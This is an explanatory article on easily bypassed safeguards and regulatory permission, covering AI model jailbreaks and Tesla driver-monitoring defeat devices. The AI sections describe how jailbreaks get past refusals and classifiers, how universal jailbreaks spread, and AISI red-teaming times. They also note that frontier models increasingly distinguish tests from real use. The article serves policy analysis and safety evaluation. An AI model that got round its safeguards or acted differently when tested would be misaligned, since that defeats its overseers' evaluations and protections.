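# Easily bypassed AI safeguards and the decision to permit a system

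## Safeguards, bypasses and permission

An AI safeguard is a measure built into or around a system to prevent dangerous use. A car that steers itself under supervision may have a cabin camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. A chatbot's developer trains it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Permission often depends on such measures. A regulator, or the developer where no regulator has a say, judges the system too dangerous on its own but acceptable with the safeguard working. Bypassing a safeguard means getting the use it exists to prevent, and this can be cheap. Drivers can buy a plastic head that a cabin camera registers as an attentive person. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 out of public use after a reported jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

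### Where safeguards sit

Developers usually start building safeguards into a language model during training. They fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, so that it declines certain requests. The examples may come from people or another AI system scoring the model's answers, as Clifford explained in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers from the time of GPT-4. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before training starts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, saw signs that this works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

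Developers place filters around the model. The main kind is the classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. Clifford described services that also use the classifier's output to warn, restrict or ban users whose requests repeatedly trigger the filter. Trained refusals and filters both block some harmless requests too, so tightening them makes the product worse for honest users.

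Sensors do a similar job in physical products. A cabin camera, or a sensor that detects hands on the steering wheel, measures a proxy for attention because no instrument measures attention directly. Someone who can reproduce the proxy can use the feature while inattentive.

Access rules apply to people rather than requests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, makes this distinction in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards prevent people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, while access safeguards prevent dangerous people from using it at all. The institute also lists maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's version of access safeguards, "trust-based access", under which the company releases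 a model only to people it does not expect to cause severe harm with it.

Where a safeguard is located affects who can tamper with it. A company's filter runs on the company's computers, out of the user's reach, but a cabin camera sits within reach in the user's car. A trained refusal is part of the model's parameters, so if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter it, the user can train the refusal away.

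Because every kind of safeguard lets some harmful requests through, developers use several in layers, an approach that Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth. Layering can protect less than simple arithmetic suggests, because an attacker looks for wording that passes every layer at once. If, for illustration, three layers each stopped nine in ten harmful requests and failed independently, one request in a thousand would get through. Against wording that passes all three, the failures are no longer independent and that figure means little. There is little evidence on how well layered safeguards work in practice, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as a key challenge for policymakers. The report also notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

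### Finding a bypass and copying one

The difficulty of bypassing a safeguard can mean either the skill, time and money the first person needs to discover a bypass, or what everyone afterwards needs to use it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Class Breaks* (2017), used door locks to show how much the two can differ. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and each lock has to be picked separately. With electronic hotel locks, one attacker may find a design flaw, make a card that opens every door, and then publish the software, so that people with no skill can open the doors too. Schneier calls a flaw of this sort, which breaks an entire class of systems, a class break.

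The difference between finding a bypass and repeating one matters to anyone deciding whether to permit a system, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 10,000 people would like to misuse a system, and getting past its safeguard takes 200 hours of skilled work. If one in a hundred has the skill and patience to do it, 100 people succeed and the safeguard stops 99 percent of would-be misusers. Then one of the 100 posts the method online, or sells a gadget that does the job for $30. The next person needs only six minutes, or $30. If nine in ten of the remaining 9,900 now go ahead, the number of misusers rises to about 9,000, and the safeguard stops only about 10 percent. Someone starting from nothing would still need 200 hours, but a test report that gave only that figure would no longer be useful once the method was posted or the gadget went on sale.

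The calculation also depends on how quickly a bypass can be fixed. If the developer runs the system on its own servers and fixes the bypass within two days, many of the 9,000 will never get to use it. A gadget in a buyer's car keeps working until the carmaker changes what the camera looks for, and a developer cannot recall a model that other people have downloaded.

Test results can mix the time it takes to find an attack with the time it takes to reuse a known one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's team needed about 10 minutes to break the older model and more than seven hours to break the newer one. Davies counts this as real progress, and it probably is. But the team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes were spent reusing an attack,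 while the seven hours look more like time spent finding one. Someone who had the team's finished method could well break the newer model in minutes.

The team was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests, rather than narrow ones, which work on few. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe because it keeps producing accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges that a serious project requires, whereas a lesser one might produce a single toxic remark. Universal jailbreaks are therefore the kind most worth copying.

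Safeguards are also easier to bypass when a user can try repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues report, from developers' own figures, that skilled attackers still succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. A safeguard that blocks 93% of attempts would produce that result if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. A high blocking rate for single requests is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent user can get.

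### Marginal risk and foreseeable misuse

Even a bypass that everyone can copy may do little harm if it unlocks something that people could get anyway. Marginal risk is the harm a system makes possible beyond what people could already do with other available tools. If a jailbroken chatbot gives information that is already in a library book or available from a free model, the jailbreak adds almost no marginal risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, contrast marginal risk with absolute risk, which is the total risk. They consider marginal risk generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and the evidence on their probability is weak. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to downloadable models and says that most evaluations still fail to make the comparison systematically.

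The result then depends on what the system is compared with. Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They are wary of the last, pointing out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a rival had killed more people. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already released. The second comparison can hide risk that accumulates across releases. To use invented numbers again, if each of ten successive models raises the risk by 5 percent over the previous one, each increase looks minor, but the total risk ends up 63 percent higher.

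The opposite shortcut is to treat a model as safe because its developer keeps it behind an online service. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that anyone who compares open release with restricted release has to examine how good the restricted model's defences are. If a bypass for those defences has been published, the restricted model may be a weak baseline for the comparison.

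Marginal risk is a measure of harm, whereas reasonably foreseeable misuse is use against the maker's instructions that the maker must plan for because ordinary human behaviour makes it predictable. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines it as use outside the intended purpose that could reasonably be expected from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Under such a definition, a warning in the manual is not enough on its own. A carmaker, for example, can foresee that a bored driver on a motorway will want to look at a phone. It is less clear how much deliberate effort a user must put in before the maker could not have been expected to foresee the misuse. A low copying cost weakens the maker's case, since a $30 purchase is more ordinary behaviour than 200 hours of engineering.

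Misuse of general-purpose models is difficult to predict. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the frameworks for anticipating it as immature, because what such a model can do depends on the prompt, the connected tools and the products that others build on it. The paper also reports that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

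### What an authority can decide

The authority may be a regulator, a ministry or a developer's own safety committee. Faced with an easy bypass, it has several options, and it can combine them:

- Permit the system as it stands, on the ground that the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Permit it on condition of stronger safeguards. OpenAI's rules take this form: a system that reaches what the company calls High capability must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it.
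- Limit who may use it. Anthropic at first gave its cybersecurity model Mythos to a handful of partners only. In July 2026 two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the US government had begun to choose who gets access to the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official told the broadcaster that it does not approve private companies' releases.
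- Withdraw it from use.
- Act against those who sell the bypass. This leaves the safeguard as weak as it was and raises the cost of copying. It suits a physical product, which has a seller and a shipment, better than a paragraph of text.

Authorities also differ in when they act. Under type approval, a regulator must approve a vehicle or feature before anyone may sell it. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, issues no approvals but has run compliance tests since 1968. The American Automotive Policy Council, which speaks for US carmakers, called the American system "trust-but verify" and type approval the reverse. It said NHTSA can take any new car from any dealer's lot, test it, and impose large fines if the car fails. The council, which has an interest in defending the American system, also told a foreign government that many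 carmakers find that system the stricter one.

The American position on AI models is harder to classify. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new frontier model before other trusted partners receive it. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, but adds that participation may prove close to compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the use of export controls against Fable and Mythos that same month turned the voluntary scheme into de facto licensing. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the government had not published the framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the range of models it covers as still unclear. California, New York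 and Illinois have meanwhile passed their own laws, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

Approval before sale requires the developer to show that the safeguard works, but the examiner can test only against bypasses known at the time. AI complicates this testing because frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns. Action after harm draws on real evidence, but only once the harm has happened. It also assumes that the authority has time to act after the first case before many more follow, and it has less time when copying costs almost nothing. For this reason, the AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess safeguards regularly after release, even if they were adequate at release.

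### Whether a weak safeguard should count

If a safeguard is easy to bypass, should an authority judge the system as if it had no safeguard, or can an imperfect safeguard still justify permitting the system?

The argument for disregarding the safeguard is that once an easy bypass is public, the safeguard mainly stops people who do not look for one, and people who intend serious harm will look. Clifford added that if a single misuse could be catastrophic, as with a biological weapon, it may be wrong to release the model until more reliable methods of prevention exist.

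The opposing view is that an imperfect safeguard can still prevent enough misuse to be adequate, because the effort of bypassing it deters people. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, by the AI Security Institute and several collaborators, develops this view into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer first commissions red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to defeat the safeguards, to estimate how much effort a bypass takes. That estimate goes into a model of how far such an obstacle dissuades real misusers, along with evidence on what the system can do and who might want to abuse it, to produce an overall level of risk. After release the developer keeps measuring, for example by paying outsiders for new jailbreaks, and strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment if the risk climbs too high.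 The weakest step is inferring deterrence from effort, because a red team can record how long a bypass takes but no one has a good way to count the people who gave up.

A rule that disregarded every safeguard that can be bypassed would disregard those of every chatbot now on sale. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. Such a rule could still permit some systems. The AI Security Institute notes that a developer can sometimes argue that a system's abilities pose an acceptable risk without any mitigation, and Clifford thought the benefits of GPT-4-era models probably outweighed their harms, largely because the models could do so little.

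The two positions therefore differ only on systems that would be unacceptable without protection. For those systems, much depends on how the harm is spread across the people who get past the safeguard. Stopping 99 of 100 inattentive drivers prevents nearly all the crashes they would have caused, but stopping 99 of 100 people who want a biological weapon may not be enough, because the one who remains could do most of the damage alone.

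## Devices that fool a car's driver monitoring

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Both steer, accelerate and brake, but a person must watch the road and take over when they go wrong. Engineers class this as Level 2, or partial, automation. The driver has little to do for long stretches but occasionally must act at once. Consumer Reports (2021), an American product-testing organisation, warned that Autopilot can shut itself off immediately in a situation it cannot handle. At 70 miles an hour a car covers about 155 metres in five seconds, so a driver reading a message at that moment may have no time to react.

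Carmakers therefore monitor the driver. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, closed a long investigation of Tesla with *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It wrote that a Level 2 car should have monitoring and usage controls that suit both the system's design and what drivers expect of it. Without these safeguards, the carmaker can only rely on drivers to follow the manual.

### What the sensors measure

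The older method of driver monitoring measures torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. A sensor detects the slight pull of a resting hand, and the car warns the driver if the sensor detects no pull for long enough. *Device That Fools Tesla’s Autopilot Is in Government’s Crosshairs* (Fleishman, 2018) reported that the permitted hands-off time varied with speed and other conditions, and that since 2016 Autopilot had switched itself off when a driver ignored three warnings.

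Steering-wheel torque is a poor proxy for attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, and an attentive driver with a light grip may still get warnings. The sensor also responds to force from any source, so the first products for fooling it were weights.

The newer method uses a cabin camera. Electrek's *Tesla’s self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* reports that Tesla's camera tracks head position and eye movement. This is closer to what matters, since a driver who faces the road is at least able to see it. Most carmakers mount the camera behind the steering wheel or on the pillar beside the windscreen, but Tesla's sits above the rear-view mirror, according to Carscoops' *A $10 Ronaldo Doll Head Is Fooling Tesla* (2026). That position could plausibly make Tesla's camera easier to fool, but the coverage of the plastic heads includes no test of this.

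### The Autopilot Buddy and the empty seat

In 2018 Dolder, Falco and Reese Partners was selling the Autopilot Buddy, a $199 attachment that took the place of the driver's hands on a Tesla's steering wheel. It was a defeat device, a product designed to make a safeguard register its conditions as met when they are not. The firm marketed it as a "nag reduction device", and one of the disclaimers on its website said it was for use on a track only.

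On June 19, 2018, NHTSA (2018) announced that it had sent the firm a cease-and-desist letter, giving it ten days to certify that it had ended all US marketing, sales and distribution. The agency said it had authority over such aftermarket devices because they are motor vehicle equipment, which it regulates. It judged the product by its primary function, disabling a safety feature, regardless of the disclaimers. Fleishman reported that by that afternoon the website had stopped taking orders from US residents but still sold to customers elsewhere. Electrek reported that knockoffs persisted. NHTSA made no requests of Tesla in the announcement, and its deputy administrator, Heidi King, called the hands-on check "an important safeguard".

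Three years later Consumer Reports tested that safeguard. On a closed half-mile track, two of its engineers got their own Tesla Model Y to drive on Autopilot with nobody in the driver's seat. One sat in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. Over several trips the car followed the painted lane lines and never warned that the driver's seat was empty. The engineers kept it below 30 miles an hour and had safety crews standing by. Jake Fisher, who ran the test, said it was "a bit frightening" how easy the safeguards were to defeat.

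The two specialists who judged that the driver monitoring could be fooled "easily" had each driven Teslas for tens of thousands of miles, and they needed a short routine to keep other checks from switching Autopilot off. But they used one cheap object and no technical equipment, and their published account made the result easy to copy.

The more damaging finding was that Tesla was not using two devices already in the car to check on the driver. The driver's seat had a weight sensor for the seat-belt warning and the airbags, and the engineers argued that Tesla could have made Autopilot depend on it. The car also had a cabin camera, but at the time Tesla used it to record clips around crashes and emergency braking, not to watch the driver in real time. BMW, Ford, General Motors and Subaru already had cameras that tracked the driver's eyes or head. About five weeks after the test, an owner posted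 the release notes from a new Model Y, which said the cabin camera could now detect and alert an inattentive driver. Consumer Reports thought this could be a major improvement if it worked.

### The recall of two million cars

NHTSA had meanwhile begun investigating Autopilot after a series of Teslas struck emergency vehicles and other obstacles. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it studies crashes and vehicles in depth. It reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489, for example because there was too little data or the other driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

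The best evidence on inattention comes from 109 of those 211 crashes, for which NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard would have been visible to someone watching the road. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten, and for less than two seconds in only 8. The agency also examined what drivers did before impact in 135 incidents. In 82 percent, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before the crash, and in 78 percent, the driver either never steered or steered less than a second before it. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. The agency inspected the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck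 in time.

NHTSA found that these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling" Tesla's criteria for an engaged driver, and took this as evidence that the criteria were too loose.

NHTSA based its argument about foreseeable misuse on this result and on a comparison with other carmakers. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak monitoring with a system that would do a great deal on its own. When a driver tried to correct the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, while the rival systems that NHTSA tested paused and resumed. NHTSA thought this discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. It also objected to the name, since "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, and rivals used words like "assist". On this reasoning, Tesla's instruction to supervise the car did not excuse the company, because the car's design encouraged drivers to stop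 paying attention. NHTSA concluded that the gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

This evidence doesn't show that cars using Autopilot crashed more often per mile than other cars. Tesla learned automatically of crashes mainly when an airbag or a similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of crashes that the police record. The agency acknowledged that the true crash rate was uncertain, and it based its finding on the circumstances of the crashes, especially how long the hazards had been in view, rather than on a simple comparison of rates. Those circumstances seem to be sound evidence of inattention, but they don't show whether Autopilot made the roads more dangerous overall.

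After a series of meetings with the agency, Tesla filed a recall on December 12, 2023, covering 2,031,220 vehicles. In the filing it conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a set of software changes:

- larger and more prominent alerts on some models
- closer monitoring just after a driver switches Autopilot on
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
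- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers whom the system has repeatedly forced off it
- an optional way of switching Autopilot on that makes it more obvious when the steering has disengaged

By January 2026, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows, Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the cars, or almost 99 percent.

When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter sent to Tesla in May, lists the agency's concerns. Drivers could turn the optional feature off, even while driving. Tesla had already altered the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks. And when the agency's test centre covered the cabin camera and compared cars with and without the recall remedy, it found no difference in when the warnings began. This suggests that the recall had done little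 for a car whose camera has no view of the driver.

The letter also lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. The table sets them beside the 467 earlier ones.

| Type of crash | Before the recall, to August 2023 | With the remedy installed, to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
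| Driver cancelled the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The mix of problems is almost the same after the remedy as before. If the remedy had largely cured one of them and not the others, that problem's share of the crashes should have fallen. However, twenty crashes are too few to prove much, and without the number of miles driven they cannot show whether crashes became rarer overall. The letter contained preliminary concerns and a request for the mileage figures from Tesla that a proper comparison would need.

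### Plastic heads

Tesla tightened its monitoring of distracted drivers in China with a software update in 2025. Many gadgets for fooling the monitoring camera followed, according to the Miami Herald's *People Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Tesla's Driver Monitoring System*, which drew on a June 2026 report in WIRED. The best known are miniature plastic heads, some modelled on Cristiano Ronaldo, Lionel Messi or Dwayne Johnson, which sellers on Chinese shopping sites describe as "travel companions" or "dashboard decorations". Electrek gives prices of $20 to $50, and Carscoops found some for $10. Other drivers use photographs, or small screens playing a video of a blinking face.

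Fooling the monitoring took no skill, and the price of a device that did it had fallen from $199 in 2018 to roughly $30, even though the sensor had become more sophisticated.

How well the doll heads work is less certain than the headlines suggest. One Model 3 owner told WIRED that he had driven for roughly 30 minutes on Autopilot without a distraction warning. Electrek and the Miami Herald also describe a 30-minute drive, apparently by the same driver, who ate sunflower seeds with one hand and filmed with the other. His account shows that a head can work, but not how often, on which software versions, or for how long. The coverage is also inconsistent about which system is involved. InsideEVs' headline is *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving*, but the man who spoke to WIRED was using Autopilot. None of these reports describes a controlled test, such as the one Consumer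 Reports ran in 2021.

Tesla had not commented publicly on the gadgets by June 20, 2026, according to the Miami Herald. Reports in the Herald, Carscoops and Electrek do not mention any response from Chinese regulators.

### How many crashes involve a defeat device

The crash investigations provide strong evidence that inattentive drivers crash, but almost none about defeat devices. NHTSA's two closing documents give no count of crashes in which the driver had used one, and the June 2026 reports on the plastic heads attribute no crashes to them.

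A steering wheel's torque sensor can log the same reading for a weight as for a driver's hand, so the car's records may not show which one was on the wheel. Some of the drivers who had "fulfilled" Tesla's criteria may therefore have used a device that no one noted, though there is no basis for estimating how many.

Early reports of a crash can wrongly suggest that no one was driving. Consumer Reports ran its test just after a Tesla hit a tree in Spring, Texas, killing both occupants. A local constable was almost certain that no one had been in the driver's seat. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that the data recovered so far showed Autopilot had not been on, and Consumer Reports cautioned that its test gave no specific insight into the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, later found that the driver had been at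 the wheel.

If one driver in a hundred used a defeat device, those drivers would have to crash 99 times as often as everyone else to cause half of all crashes. Someone asleep behind a plastic head may well be far more dangerous than a driver who glances at a phone, but the difference would have to be enormous for defeat devices to cause more harm than ordinary inattention. Unless the devices become very common, most of the harm probably comes from people who never tried to fool the monitoring system.

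### Whose fault a fooled sensor is

Electrek condemns the drivers and sellers but argues that Tesla shares the blame. The company has known for years that some customers try to defeat its monitoring, yet a motionless plastic object can apparently fool the camera. Tesla could hardly deny that these devices were foreseeable by 2026, after the Autopilot Buddy, the empty-seat test and its own recall for misuse. It is also the only party that can change every car at once, and the recall showed that it can update the software in nearly all of them.

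Those who blame the driver or the seller can reply that NHTSA's finding dealt with a different kind of conduct. The agency described people whose attention lapsed in a car that encouraged them to relax. Someone who buys a plastic head and mounts it in the car is deliberately defeating the camera, and the seller knows it. If the carmaker is held responsible for this too, it might be that no monitoring could ever be good enough, since drivers can switch to a video screen when a plastic head stops working. The sequence of events in China suggests that stricter monitoring may even create customers for the gadgets.

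The reply has some merit, but it proves less than it seems to. The maker's share of the blame ought to depend on how easily it could have prevented the bypass. In 2021 Tesla could have checked a seat sensor that was already in the car, so the driver's bad intentions are a weak excuse for that failure. A screen showing a realistic moving face is much harder to guard against, and most of the fault in that case does shift to the people who sell and use it. The plastic head falls between the two, probably nearer to the empty seat, because a head that never blinks or turns is unlike a real driver's. Electrek suggests checking for signs of life and comparing the head with the position of the body. These checks would also produce some false alarms for attentive drivers, and without figures on how many, it is difficult to say how strict Tesla should be.

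A regulator has to consider more than who is at fault. People in other cars did not choose to fool the monitoring with a plastic head, and their risk is the same whoever is to blame. A standard for industrial machinery already expects designers to ask why a worker would want to defeat a guard. A carmaker could likewise ask what would make a driver want to fool the monitoring, such as tiresome warnings.

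### Recalls and sellers in place of approval

NHTSA never had the chance to refuse Autopilot, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. No standard required driver monitoring when Consumer Reports ran its test, and William Wallace, who managed the organisation's safety policy, urged NHTSA to require it. Without a standard, NHTSA can address weak monitoring only as a possible defect. It must then show an unreasonable risk to safety, and the most persuasive proof is a record of crashes. The earliest crashes in the Autopilot analysis date from January 2018, and the recall came almost six years later. European regulators approve such systems before sale, and can ask for evidence about the monitoring then.

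A case from September 2026, though unrelated to driver monitoring, shows how manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles before the regulator checks the certification. On September 3, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals that the company had certified itself. NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind the certification the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

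NHTSA has power over vehicles and equipment already on the road. It can demand information from a carmaker, and in 2024 the penalty for failing to answer fully was up to $27,168 per violation per day, capped at about $136 million for a related series. It can also pursue a recall or, far more quickly, order the seller of an add-on to stop, as it did in 2018 with a ten-day deadline. It does not police drivers, who answer mainly to state traffic law, so it can act against the carmaker and the seller of a device that fools the monitoring, but not against the driver who uses it.

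The second of these powers would be harder to use against the plastic heads than against the Autopilot Buddy. The Buddy was openly marketed to Americans as a way to reduce Tesla's warnings. The heads are sold as decorations, an apparently innocent use, by many sellers on overseas shopping sites. If they became common in the United States, a recall might be more practical.

NHTSA's current engineering analysis of FSD examines whether the system detects when glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. It does not concern the plastic heads, though news reports sometimes conflate the two. The agency opened a preliminary inquiry in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency must complete it before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles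 over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in 2025 with *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*. That inquiry concerns running red lights and other traffic violations, and covers about 2.9 million vehicles.

The visibility analysis is based on nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA planned to examine six more incidents.

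On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla further questions. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it observed that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to step in. That observation connects the inquiry to driver monitoring. If a warning comes only just before impact, even an attentive driver has little time to react, and a driver who has put a plastic head in front of the camera is likely to have less.

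Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026) reported further deaths, based on filings that carmakers must make to NHTSA. The filings list Autopilot or FSD as engaged, but this does not establish that either system caused the crash. Redactions in the public records also limit what outsiders can learn about the drivers' actions.

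## Approving supervised driving in Europe

In the European Union, a carmaker needs type approval from a national vehicle authority before it can offer a system like FSD. Tesla applied to the Dutch authority, RDW, which issues about 50,000 approvals a year for whole vehicles and components. On April 10, 2026, after more than 18 months of examination, RDW approved FSD (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. About a dozen EU countries had accepted the Dutch decision by early December, and an EU-wide vote was due on December 15.

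### An exemption from the usual rules

FSD could not get an ordinary approval because it does not fully comply with UN Regulation 171, the international standard for Level 2 systems, which the regulation calls "driver control assistance systems". Countries negotiate such standards at UNECE, a United Nations commission in Geneva, and the EU applies them. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), said the main difference between FSD and the systems already on sale is that FSD does not require the driver to take a continuous physical part in driving. Its speed control can also follow other traffic when the speed limit it has detected is uncertain.

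Jakobi writes in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, which lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if the applicant shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require. Ford's hands-off system for motorways got approval the same way.

An Article 39 approval is provisional and at first covers only the country that grants it. Any other EU country may recognise it, and Lithuania and Estonia were among the first to do so, as ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* reported. For the approval to cover the rest of the EU, the European Commission must authorise it after a vote by a committee of national representatives. The vote passes if at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population, are in favour. If the vote fails, the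 existing national approvals lapse within six months.

A yes vote would also require the Commission to start adapting the general standard to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take around two years, after which other carmakers could use the standard too. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, objected that a vote on one company's product had become a major policy decision, which the committee would take in private.

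### What RDW tested

RDW's argument for FSD relies heavily on driver monitoring. RDW first called FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems because of "continuous strict monitoring" of the driver. In June, after the Dutch infrastructure minister had explained the approval to parliament, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gave the same reason for a weaker claim, that FSD is "at least as safe" as the others, which is all that Article 39 requires. Jukka Juhola, a specialist at Traficom, likewise called the driver's active monitoring and intervention the system's primary means of managing risk. If a driver can fool the monitoring, most of this argument no longer applies to that driver.

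RDW spent more than 3,000 hours on over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that test vehicles had driven in Europe with FSD. It checked how Tesla had collected the data and compared the results with those of recent Teslas without the system. But a test driver has little reason to put a plastic head in front of the camera, so this comparison is probably a poor guide to what owners determined to fool the monitoring will do. RDW's published accounts of its own tests mention no attempt to fool it.

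After the approval, RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. RDW said in June that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres, or only about 600 kilometres per car, without any relevant incidents, though it did not define "relevant". If, for illustration, ordinary driving causes one death per 200 million kilometres, we would expect about 0.12 deaths in 24 million kilometres. Even if FSD tripled that rate, there would probably be no deaths over that distance.

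Outsiders cannot check much of this, because RDW treats what manufacturers submit as commercially sensitive. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla had asked for the safety file to stay sealed. RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively". Emails obtained by Reuters also raise questions about how freely RDW could work. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in them Tesla pushed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000.

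### What Regulation 171 requires of driver monitoring

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires a car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The hands count as disengaged when they leave the steering wheel, and the eyes when they look away from every area relevant to driving at that moment, which excludes the dashboard. The car must judge where the driver is looking at least from gaze direction. It may also use head position if it cannot determine the gaze, or if head position reveals the distraction sooner. A glance back at the road must last at least 200 milliseconds to count, and the carmaker needs a way to deal with drivers who repeatedly look away briefly.

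The table shows the maximum time the car has to respond after the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away. These limits apply above 10 km/h and come from the original version of the regulation, which took effect in September 2024.

| Response | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road | 5 seconds |
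| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 15 or 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Instruction to take control immediately | no separate deadline | 13 seconds |
| Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 25 or 30 seconds | 18 seconds |

Under the new rules, a car travelling at 120 km/h covers about 600 metres before it has to begin stopping for a driver who has looked away. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) explains that the older rules required a car to check only the driver's hands, and allowed a minute, or two kilometres at that speed, before the system had to switch itself off. Mütze, who works on automation at ETSC, welcomed the addition of eye monitoring but thought the five-second limit was too long. Research had found that looking away for more than two seconds at least doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, and a separate EU rule on distraction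 warnings already set a limit of 3.5 seconds at higher speeds.

Some of the regulation's other requirements address weaknesses that Consumer Reports and NHTSA found in American Teslas. The system may start only if the driver is in the driver's seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor the driver. If the car temporarily cannot tell where the driver is looking, the system must not take the car out of its lane. The system must lock out a driver who stays disengaged for long periods, at the latest after the car has had to begin more than one safe stop. This lock-out need last only until the driver next restarts the car, whereas Tesla's American recall introduced a one-week suspension.

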